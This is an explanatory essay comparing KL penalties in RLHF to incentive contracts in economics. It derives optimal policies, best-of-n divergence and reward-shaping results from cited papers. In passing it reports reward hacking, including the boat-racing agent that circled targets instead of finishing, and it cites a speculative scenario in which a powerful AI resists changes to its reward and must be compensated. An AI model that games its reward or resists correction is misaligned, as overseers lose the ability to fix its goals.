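# KL penalties to a reference policy as the real cost of incentives in RLHF

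## What RLHF optimizes and what a contract pays for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The standard version also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of that movement is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

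The score is an incentive, and economics has a well-developed theory of incentives. In that theory, an employer who promises a bonus has to pay it, which limits how large a bonus is worth promising. Nobody has to pay the score in RLHF, because it is only a number inside a training run. One possible limit on how strong the reward should be is that a stronger reward moves the model further from the reference policy, and the KL penalty counts that movement as a cost to the designer. To judge this idea, we first need to know what RLHF maximizes and what an employer maximizes.

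### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They started from GPT-3, a model that had learned to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The model that comes out of this step is the reference policy, written π0. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole answer y, so π0(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y to the prompt in front of it. (The mathematics below works one prompt at a time and averages over prompts at the end, so the notation leaves the prompt out.)

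Next the contractors ranked answers, between four and nine to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number r(y). The loss for one pair is

−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a gap in scores into a probability. A gap of 1 amounts to a prediction that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 to a prediction of 88%. Only gaps enter the loss. Someone could add 100 to every score and the reward model would fit the comparisons exactly as well, so Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, at the average score of the demonstrations.

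That score is the proxy reward. It predicts the verdicts of the contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The designer wants good answers, and the proxy tracks their quality imperfectly. To measure how imperfectly, researchers need a stand-in for true quality that is practical to query many thousands of times. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as this stand-in. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. The large model's score is the gold reward and the small model's score is the proxy. The distinction matters because the proxy can keep rising while the gold reward falls, a stage researchers call overoptimization.

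Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training, π, begins as a copy of π0. In each episode, it receives one prompt, produces one answer, and gets a score. The proximal policy optimization algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT was trained this way on 31,000 prompts. Afterward, the contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters.

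As Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, after a model's initial training, developers now supplement RLHF with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. RLHF still dominates the work on preferences and style, where no such check exists.

### The penalty and the policy it produces

If reward is the only objective, the optimal policy puts all of its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Such a model would answer a request for a poem with the same poem every time. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The common remedy is to penalize the policy for diverging from the reference policy π0.

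The KL divergence of π from π0 is

KL(π‖π0) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y)/π0(y) ).

KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of the factor by which each answer has become more probable than it was under the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits), so an answer that has become 2.72 times as probable contributes one nat. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

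Take an invented example with two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each half the time and the trained model gives A 90% of the time. Then

KL = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

A model that always answered A would have a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum from an even split between two answers. The penalty in RLHF averages over the trained model's answers. Averaging over the reference policy's answers instead would give 0.511 nats for the original pair of policies.

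Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible for real text. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert shows code that instead samples an answer from the model in training, computes the answer's log-probability under that model and under the reference policy, and subtracts the second from the first. The average difference over many samples estimates the KL divergence.

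The training objective is then

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where E stands for the average over answers drawn from π, r is the proxy reward, and β is the KL coefficient, a positive number that the designer chooses. Korbak and colleagues describe β as settling how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from π0.

Finding the best policy takes only a few lines. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine into one:

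J(π) = −β · E[ log π(y) − log( π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

The expression π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) is nearly a policy, except that its values do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and let q(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Substituting q gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖q).

The first term does not depend on π at all. The second is zero when π equals q and negative otherwise. So q is the optimum:

π(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

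The optimal policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update of π0. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its score. A poor score makes an answer rarer without ruling it out. The reward and β appear only as a ratio, so doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. The incentive strength is therefore the scale of the reward divided by β.

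In the two-answer example, let A score 1 and B score 0. The optimum for four values of β, by direct calculation from the formula, is:

| β | Probability of A | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.455 | 0.900 | 0.368 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 |

When β is 10, the model stays very close to the reference policy. Lowering β to 0.1 brings it nearly to the policy that reward maximization alone would produce, which puts all its probability on one answer.

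The formula gives the exact optimum, which a training run only approximates, because the run stops after finitely many steps and a neural network may not be able to represent q. The exponential form is fairly robust. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also treats the problem with a cap on KL divergence instead of a penalty. The solution has the same form, and the size of the cap determines the number that divides the reward. Other researchers also describe KL as if it were capped. Lambert writes of spending a "KL budget", and Gao and colleagues describe KL distance as "a resource to be spent".

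### Best-of-n

A designer can also raise the reward with no reinforcement learning at all. Best-of-n means drawing n answers from the reference policy, scoring each with the reward model and keeping the highest. The price is computation, since every reply now takes n answers to produce. The method is popular in practice, and for theory it has the attraction that its divergence from π0 follows a simple formula:

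KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this gives 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 5.91. Once n is large, each doubling adds just under 0.7 nats. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000 in one experiment, or about 10 nats.

The formula comes from a short argument in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024). For an answer y, let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y. For y to win, the other n − 1 draws must all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could have produced y, so best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of y by n·u^(n−1). The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1)·log u. Among winning answers, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the factor averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

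The argument assumes that answers never repeat and scores never tie. For the formula to be exact, Mroueh requires that different answers have different scores, that there be infinitely many possible answers, and that the scores under the reference policy have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution function. No language model meets these conditions exactly, because each of its answers has a nonzero probability. Papers still quoted the formula as an equality for years. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general an upper bound.

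Their counterexample again uses an even split between two answers. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws are the worse one, which has probability 1/2^n. The true divergence stays below log 2, or 0.693 nats, for every n, while the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit.

How much this matters for real text depends on how probable the individual answers are. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ at one in a million, that bound is less than 0.0005 nats. With n = 1,000 and the same δ, it is about 2 nats, so keeping it small at larger n requires much rarer answers. Any particular paragraph is usually rare enough, so Gui and colleagues treat the formula as nearly exact for language models. But it can be badly wrong for a prompt that invites "yes" or "no".

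Best-of-n also achieves a high win rate for its KL divergence from the reference policy. At n = 16, the selected answer outscores a fresh draw from the reference policy 94% of the time (in general, n/(n + 1)). According to Gui and colleagues, no other policy at the same KL divergence could improve on that by as much as one percentage point. Their result relies on the same continuity assumption as the formula.

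### The hidden-action contract

In economics, the principal sets an incentive and the agent responds to it. The classic model of their relationship comes from work by Bengt Holmström in 1979 and by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) states it compactly.

The agent chooses an action that the principal cannot observe. Each action has an effort cost to the agent, and more effort makes good outcomes more likely without guaranteeing them. The principal sees only the outcome, so she can tie the wage only to that. She announces in advance what she will pay for each possible outcome. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected wage minus effort cost, and the principal ends up with

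expected value of the output − expected wage.

Two conditions usually restrict what she can offer. Limited liability means the wage cannot fall below some floor, normally zero, so she cannot fine the agent for a bad result. The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well under the contract as by refusing it. Limited liability already secures participation if refusing is worth zero to the agent and one of the actions requires no effort, because the agent can then sign, do nothing and be no worse off.

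An example from Ivanov and colleagues has convenient numbers. They place the choice inside a longer game; taken as a single decision it works out as follows. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal, and failure is worth nothing. Working costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time. Idling is free and succeeds 10% of the time. Without a wage the agent idles and the principal can expect 0.16. Now let her pay a wage w for success and nothing for failure. The agent is willing to work if

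0.9w − 0.8 ≥ 0.1w

which means that w must be at least 1. At w = 1 the expected output is 1.40 and the expected wage is 0.90, and the principal keeps 0.50.

The agent comes out 0.10 ahead after subtracting effort. The principal could keep that 0.10 if effort were visible, because she could pay exactly 0.80 for it and be left with 0.60. She could also keep it if the law let her pay 0.90 for success and collect 0.10 from the agent after a failure. Hidden effort and limited liability rule out both options. She can still avoid paying more than she needs to. Raising w from 1 to 1.2 would leave the agent's choice unchanged and cut her own payoff from 0.50 to 0.32.

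## Why the reward itself costs the designer nothing

The employer in that example pays 0.90 of her expected output in wages, but a designer who trains a language model pays no wage. Finding where the wage drops out of the mathematics helps show which costs remain.

### The two objectives side by side

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the choice of a reward as a variant of the contract problem. The principal is whoever supplies the reward model, the agent is the language model, the outcome is the answer, and the contract is the list of scores for possible answers. Most of the terms match:

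| | Employment contract | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The payment depends on | the observed outcome | the answer |
| The agent's cost | effort | β · KL(π‖π0) |
| The agent maximizes | expected wage − effort cost | expected reward − β · KL(π‖π0) |
| The principal maximizes | expected value of output − expected wage | expected quality of the answers |

The match between RLHF and a wage contract fails in the last row. In Wang and colleagues' model, the principal maximizes the user's expected utility and subtracts nothing for the scores. A wage, by contrast, is a transfer from the employer to the worker. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), the employer's and the worker's payoffs always add up to the value of the output minus the cost of effort. The wage influences which action the worker takes and divides this total between the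 two, whereas RLHF has no second party to take a share.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation in a system of two models, a solver that attempts a task and an auditor that can flag the attempt as wrong. The designer first assigns a value to each result. In the paper's toy version, a correct, unflagged answer is worth 1, a caught error 0.5, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected error −1. An outer program then tries different training rewards and keeps those that produce the most value. False alarms lower the total because needless reviews are wasteful. The training rewards themselves are not subtracted, however large, since the principal "does not directly care about the agents' training rewards". The method cut hallucinations on programming benchmarks by up to 52% with a 7-billion-parameter model.

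A penalty can be ineffective even if the designer gives up nothing to impose it. In the equilibrium of Agarwal and colleagues' basic model, the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards. If the designer punishes the solver more heavily, the auditor checks less often and the solver behaves no better on average. The equilibrium is not generally stable, so they keep adjusting the rewards during training.

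### Shifting and scaling the reward

Suppose the designer adds a constant c to every score. The objective becomes

E[r(y)] + c − β · KL(π‖π0).

Since c is the same for every policy, it doesn't change which policy is best. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that the optimal policy stays the same even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

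In an employment contract this constant is the base salary. An extra 10 for every outcome leaves the worker's choice of effort unchanged and costs the employer 10. She therefore wants the base as low as possible, and two constraints stop her from lowering it. The participation constraint keeps it high enough for the worker to sign. Limited liability may keep it higher still. According to *Providing Certainty* (2026), a worker without limited liability earns no rent in the standard model, because the employer can cut the wage for all outcomes alike. (A rent is whatever the worker gains beyond what he needs to accept the job.)

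Neither constraint costs the designer anything in RLHF. She could add a million points to every answer's score and get the same policy. She also has no reason to, because training does not require the model's agreement. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers commonly center the scores on zero to reduce their variance, so a poor choice of zero point may make a training run noisier, but it does not change the optimum.

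Wang and colleagues restrict the scores to the range from 0 to B, which they compare to limited liability. The lower limit has no effect alone, since the designer can shift any bounded reward until its lowest value is zero. Together, the two limits cap the gap between the best and worst scores, and they prove that the KL divergence then grows at most in proportion to B/β. They impose the cap to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores with poor answers. The cap limits the strength of the incentive but doesn't save the designer any money.

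Multiplying the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the gaps between them. The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to β, so multiplying the reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. For example, scores of 0 and 3 with β = 1 produce the same policy as scores of 0 and 300 with β = 100. An employer who multiplied her bonuses by 100 would face a much larger wage bill, but the designer sets both the reward and the KL penalty and can raise either without spending money.

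### The imaginary wage bill

Now imagine that the score is money and that β·KL is a real effort cost to the model. What would the designer have to pay for a given policy? Solving the formula for the optimal policy for r gives

r(y) = β · log( π(y)/π0(y) ) + β · log Z.

The last term is a constant, so any other number c can replace it without changing the policy:

r(y) = β · log( π(y)/π0(y) ) + c.

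Every policy that gives positive probability to the same answers as π0 is therefore optimal for some reward, which is unique apart from c. Contracts in general cannot induce every action. Dütting and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz that no wage can induce an action if the worker can produce the same distribution of outcomes at lower cost by randomizing among other actions. A KL penalty rules this out, because randomizing among policies costs at least as much on average as using the single policy with the same answer probabilities. In a similar economic model, called flexible moral hazard, the agent chooses the whole distribution of output. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) notes that every distribution in that model can also be implemented by some contract.

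Averaging the last formula over the trained model's answers gives the wage bill:

expected wage = β · KL(π‖π0) + c.

The effort cost is β·KL, so c, the rest of the expected wage, is the agent's rent. An agent that refuses the contract can stay at π0 with no effort and no wage, so refusing is worth zero. The participation constraint therefore holds with equality at c = 0, where the expected wage equals β·KL.

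At c = 0, however, the wage is negative for every answer that has become rarer than it was under π0. If the law forbids negative wages, c has to rise until the lowest wage is zero. At that point c equals β·log Z, where Z is the normalizing constant for the new, non-negative wages.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model's reference policy responds to a political prompt with a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, the designer sets the rewards at 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one, a wider gap than the user's. The next section explains why she might exaggerate. The weights are then 0.9 for the left-leaning answer and 0.1·e³ = 2.01 for the neutral one. Their sum, Z, is 2.91, so the resulting policy gives the left-leaning answer about 31% of the time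 and the neutral one about 69%.

If the rewards were wages, the designer would pay 3 for 69% of answers, or 2.07 on average. Of that, 1.00 would compensate the agent for effort and the other 1.07, which is log 2.91, would be rent. She could avoid the rent by paying 1.93 for a neutral answer and charging 1.07 for a left-leaning one.

The bill rises quickly with the reward. These figures apply the same formulas to other rewards for the neutral answer, with β still at 1:

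| Reward for the neutral answer | Its probability | Expected wage | Effort cost (β·KL) | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 2.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 5.87 | 2.15 | 3.72 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 12.00 | 2.30 | 9.70 |

The rent keeps growing, but the effort cost levels off near log 10, or 2.30, because the model can do no more than give the neutral answer every time.

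If the designer had to pay rewards as wages, in the same units as the user's utility and never negative, it would be best to offer no bonus at all. Training with rewards of 0 and 3 raises the user's expected utility from 1.10 to 1.69, a gain of 0.59, but the expected wage would be 2.07. Even a first bonus of 0.01 would cost more than it gained. It would make the neutral answer more likely by about 0.0009, which is worth 0.0009 to the user, and cost about 0.001, mostly for neutral answers that the model would have given anyway. Larger bonuses do worse. In RLHF the designer can take the whole gain of 0.59 without paying a wage.

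The rent can also be large when the KL divergence is tiny. In an invented case, the reference policy gives an abusive answer once in 1,000 replies, and the designer wants to reduce this to once in a billion. The KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats. But an employer who cannot impose fines has to pay for every acceptable answer to have something to withhold after an abusive one. The abusive answer becomes a million times rarer, so the rent is β·log 1,000,000, or 13.8 when β is 1. So β·KL matches the imaginary wage bill only if the employer can impose fines.

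The designer pays neither the rent nor the compensation for effort. The KL penalty corresponds to a worker's effort cost, but it is there because the designer wrote it into the objective, whereas a worker finds effort tiring whatever the contract says.

### When payments are real

Some uses of AI do involve wages. Dütting and colleagues discuss a brand that hires an AI agent to produce a marketing campaign. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic currently charge by the token or by subscription, but the brand might prefer to pay according to profit or audience engagement. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models such an agent as maximizing the user's payment minus the cost of the task, and acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. The company has real costs and can keep what it earns, so the arithmetic of wages and rents applies to it.

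Ivanov and colleagues argue that methods for adjusting agents' rewards ignore the cost of the adjustments. Their criticism concerns agents that belong to different owners, where a principal has to pay for influence. It does not apply to a developer who trains her own model, because she can change the objective directly.

The points in an RLHF run are not a rent in the economist's sense, because the model cannot save or spend them. An AI system could itself collect a rent only if it received something it could keep and use. Computing power beyond what a task required would be a rent if the system could spend the surplus on its own goals. Contract theory suggests that such rents would be larger for complex tasks that are hard to monitor. Competition would reduce them, and copying a model is much cheaper than training another worker. The theory is less useful for harm from an action the principal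 never considered, because in standard models she knows all the agent's options. She could lose a great deal from such an action without the agent receiving a large payment.

### Strength is free and accuracy is not

RLHF is still expensive. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) lists the human effort of collecting preference data as one of its limitations. Rafailov and colleagues point to the compute needed to train several language models and generate answers throughout training. RLHF also takes engineers' time.

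Most of this money buys a more accurate reward. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the judgements of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose judgements they had trained on. More comparisons or more careful contractors might raise those figures. Doubling every score would leave them unchanged, because each pair of answers would stay in the same order. It would double the incentive strength, but the designer could also do that by halving β in a configuration file.

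The amount of computation can also change while the incentive stays fixed. Rafailov and colleagues used the inverted formula above to train a policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization, optimizes the same objective with the same β but needs much less computation. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it performed at least as well as existing methods.

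The separation between strength and accuracy has exceptions. With best-of-n, pushing harder towards high scores means sampling more answers per reply, which requires more computation. A reinforcement learning run may likewise need more steps to reach a policy further from the reference. Strength can also make accuracy more valuable, since a more distant policy may need more comparison data to support it. These are costs of applying the reward or correcting its errors, not payments to the model.

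### Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) begins from a difference between human agents and AI systems. Human agents "come with their own utility functions", so an employer has to give them a reason to put her interests ahead of theirs. An AI system gets its goal from its designer, and in principle the two share it. This raises the question of why an agent that needs no wage would need incentives at all.

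Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict arises anyway, because the goal the designer writes down differs from the one she has. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle around the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a faulty reward to an incomplete contract, which does not state what should happen in every circumstance. Rewards and contracts have gaps for similar reasons. Neither the designer nor the lawyer can foresee everything, and both may decide that covering another case is not worth the work. A contract cannot depend on facts that a court is unable to verify, and a reward cannot include goals that no known learning method can implement. Both the designer and the lawyer may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to revise the terms later.

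On this account, misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable. People cope with incomplete contracts partly because law and custom fill the gaps. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even though her contract does not mention vases, because she knows that someone may charge her for the damage or fire her. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes would ignore the vase.

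A standard remedy for the incentive problem in economics is to sell the firm to the worker, who pays a lump sum and then keeps all the profit. This works if the worker is wealthy enough and does not mind risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that the equivalent for an AI system is to give it the true human utility function. The obstacle in RLHF is that nobody can write this function down. The lump sum is not an obstacle, since it is only a constant in the reward.

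Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider one kind of system that might require something like payment. If a powerful AI could resist changes to its reward, its designers might have to compensate it for losing the old reward before they could install a better one. They describe this idea as speculative.

Economics also offers a reason for weak incentives that does not depend on the wage bill. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, a strong bonus for the measured parts draws effort away from the others. A teacher on a bonus for test scores may drill students for the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car, whose designer may have to weaken the reward for speed if they cannot reliably reward cooperation with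 other drivers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds a theory of reward hacking on the same result.

A school would have this reason to keep the bonus small even if a donor paid for it. The designer in RLHF is in the same position because reward points cost her nothing and the reward model measures only part of what she wants.

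## Who bears the cost of divergence

The KL penalty is part of the objective the model is trained on, so it is a cost to the model, as agent, but not necessarily to the designer, as principal. The penalty may represent effort, as in an economic contract, or insurance against errors in the reward. It may also help describe the model the designer wants, in which case it is not a cost at all. These explanations differ most clearly when the reward contains no errors, so that case is a useful test of each.

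### Divergence as the agent's effort

In flexible moral hazard models, which go back to a 1987 paper by Holmström and Milgrom, the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the outcomes. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* reviews later work and lists two recent models, one by Mattsson and Weibull and one by Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, in which the agent's cost depends on the KL divergence between an initial distribution and the one he chooses. The language model in RLHF is such an agent, with π0 as the initial distribution.

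Hébert (2018), in *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt*, applies costs of this kind to corporate finance. An entrepreneur sells an investor a security, a promise to pay s(x) if the project returns x. The entrepreneur then chooses the distribution of returns, which the investor cannot observe, at a cost that grows with its divergence from a baseline. Since the entrepreneur keeps only x − s(x), he may work too little or take too much risk. Hébert shows that the variance of the security's payoff summarizes the resulting welfare loss. Debt pays a fixed sum, or the whole return if that is smaller. It has the lowest variance of any limited-liability security with the same expected value, so it is the best security in Hébert's benchmark model.

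A short derivation for KL costs, separate from Hébert's own, shows where the variance comes from. Let Var(r) be the variance of the reward over the reference policy's answers. When β is large compared with the differences in reward,

log Z ≈ E₀[r]/β + Var(r)/(2β²)

where E₀ is the average over the reference policy's answers. The expected reward under the optimal policy is about E₀[r] + Var(r)/β. Since log(π/π0) = r/β − log Z, averaging over the trained model's answers gives

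KL(π‖π0) ≈ Var(r)/(2β²).

The expected reward rises by Var(r)/β, and the effort cost, β·KL, cancels half of that gain. For the even split between answers that score 1 and 0, the variance is 0.25. At β = 1, the formula gives a KL of 0.125 nats, close to the exact value of 0.111. At β = 0.1, it gives 12.5 nats, but the exact value is 0.693, so the formula is useful only for weak incentives.

The same calculation gives the loss in Hébert's model. When the entrepreneur gives up s(x), he chooses a different distribution than he would if he kept everything. The loss is β times the KL divergence between the two distributions, or about Var(s)/(2β). An error e in a designer's reward can be treated the same way as the security. If the designer counts β·KL as her own loss, a small error reduces her payoff by about Var(e)/(2β). An error that is the same for every answer causes no loss because it has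 no variance.

Hébert's entrepreneur bears the cost of his choice, so any welfare calculation should include it. In RLHF, Var(r)/(2β²) measures how far the model moves from the reference policy, but it doesn't measure whether that movement harms anyone.

*Flexible moral hazard problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) studies contracts for an agent who can choose any distribution over outputs, at a cost that rises as higher outputs become more likely. For a contract to implement a given distribution, the agent's benefit from making each output slightly more likely must equal his cost of doing so. With a KL cost, this condition gives the formula from the previous section, r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π0(y)) + c. In older models, the employer also pays more for outcomes that are good evidence of effort. Georgiadis and colleagues find that the strength of this evidence does not affect pay when the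 agent can choose any distribution.

KL penalties nevertheless fall outside the assumptions of Georgiadis and colleagues because, as Krähmer (2026) points out in *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, divergences do not always rise as outcomes improve. A KL penalty penalizes a model for moving towards worse answers as well as better ones. So although Georgiadis and colleagues can show that wages increase with output, rewards under a KL penalty need not increase with quality. For example, a mediocre answer that the designer wants five times as often needs a bonus of β·log 5, while an excellent answer that is already common enough needs none.

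The comparison with Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 multitask model, in which a strong bonus for measured work draws effort away from other work, also breaks down. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2018) concludes that it is typically best to avoid high-powered incentives, and gives the example of Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. The harm arises because the worker's attention is limited, but under a KL penalty, keeping the reference policy's level of unmeasured quality incurs no penalty.

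Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are long, and 80% of long answers are accurate compared with 90% of short ones. The reward is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. At β = 1, the share of long answers rises to 73% and overall accuracy falls from 85% to 82.7%. Even an unlimited reward would lower accuracy only to 80%, because the optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of equally scored answers by the same factor, which leaves accuracy among long answers unchanged. Mattsson and Weibull (2023), in *An analytically solvable principal-agent model*, adopt a related axiom, that merging outcomes with the same pay does not change the agent's effort cost.

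At the optimum, unmeasured quality falls only if high-scoring answers were already worse in that respect under the reference policy. A trained neural network can do worse than this optimum because it uses the same parameters for every answer.

### A designer who exaggerates

If divergence counts only as the model's effort, a designer has good reason to induce more of it. Wang and colleagues show how, treating the contract problem as a Stackelberg game in which the designer moves first and the model responds. The designer chooses the reward between 0 and B that gives the user the highest expected utility, E[U(y)], even if that reward differs from U. The model then adopts the optimal policy for that reward.

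The political example from the previous section, with β = 1, shows why the user would exaggerate. Honest rewards, equal to her own values of 1 and 2, raise the share of neutral answers only from 10% to 23% and give her an expected utility of 1.23. Exaggerated rewards of 0 and 3 give her 1.69. The KL divergence is 0.07 nats with honest rewards and 1.00 with exaggerated rewards.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward has a simple form: B for every answer above a threshold and 0 for every answer below it. The proof considers a small increase in the reward for one answer, y. That answer becomes more likely and all the others become less likely in proportion, so the user's expected utility changes at the rate

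π(y) · ( U(y) − E[U] ) / β.

The rate is positive if y is better than the trained model's average answer, so the designer should raise y's reward until it reaches B. She should lower the reward for any answer worse than average to 0. The threshold is the average utility under the policy that these rewards produce. Only one value satisfies this condition, and a simple search finds it from a sample of the reference policy's answers. In the political example with B = 3, the threshold is 1.69 and the best rewards are 0 and 3.

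Without a cap B on the reward, the designer would keep raising the reward for the neutral answer indefinitely. Wang and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most TB/β for the methods they test, which apply the reward to each token in an answer of up to T tokens. The limit is tighter for a reward applied once per answer. As 1/β rises, the KL divergence grows at the rate Var(r)/β, where the variance is over the trained model's answers. A reward between 0 and B has a variance of at most B²/4, so the KL divergence cannot exceed B²/(8β²). With B = 3 and β = 1, the limit is 1.125 nats, close to the actual divergence of 1.00.

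The experiments steered already trained models as they generated text, without retraining them. Most used Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, with a public reward model standing in for the user's utility. A smooth curve replaced the sharp threshold so that tiny differences would not flip the reward. On one set of prompts, Qwen's average reward was 2.76 without steering, 3.23 with an existing search method and 3.33 when the same method used the shaped reward.

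GPT-4 also judged the answers to 300 prompts, because the shaping targets that same reward model. The shaped reward won or tied in an average of 67% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the alternative, and in 59% to 76% in individual settings.

Another of the paper's tests suggests that divergence harms the user. Raising the incentive strength without a cap increased the average reward, but GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as the unsteered model's in fewer than 40% of cases. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this. The paper's theory represents the danger only through the cap B, and the designer faces no penalty for divergence within that cap.

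### When the designer pays per nat

Suppose instead that each nat costs the designer λ, in the same units as the user's utility. She wants to maximize

E[U(y)] − λ · KL(π‖π0).

This is the RLHF objective with U in place of r and λ in place of β, so the policy she wants is π(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(U(y)/λ). The model will adopt this policy if r/β and U/λ differ only by a constant, so her best reward is the true utility U multiplied by β/λ. She should exaggerate U if λ is smaller than β, report it honestly if the two are equal, and understate it if λ is larger.

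The table applies this to the political example, with β = 1. Each value is the user's expected utility minus λ·KL. Leaving the reference policy unchanged gives a value of 1.10.

| Cost per nat (λ) | Best gap between the rewards | Value at the best gap | Value with honest rewards (gap 1) | Value with exaggerated rewards (gap 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
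| 1 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.09 | −0.32 |

Compared with honesty, exaggeration adds 0.46 to the user's utility and 0.93 nats to the divergence, so it is better only if λ, the penalty per nat, is below about 0.49. When λ is 2, even the honest reward is slightly worse than no training.

In this two-answer case, exaggerating the rewards has the same effect as lowering β. Rewards of 0 and 3 at β = 1 produce the same policy as truthful rewards at β = 1/3. A designer who controls β can set it equal to λ and report the user's utility truthfully. Exaggeration is more useful if someone else has fixed β or if she wants a different incentive strength for each prompt. Wang and colleagues use the second reason to distinguish their method from tuning β.

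The sharp threshold also depends on divergence being free for the designer. If she faces both a cap B on reward and a cost λ per nat of divergence, her best reward rises linearly with utility, at a slope of β/λ, until it reaches B. The line becomes a vertical step only as λ approaches zero. In the experiments with a loose cap, making the smooth curve steeper first raised the average reward and then lowered it. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the policy moving too far from the reference, which is what one would expect if λ were above zero.

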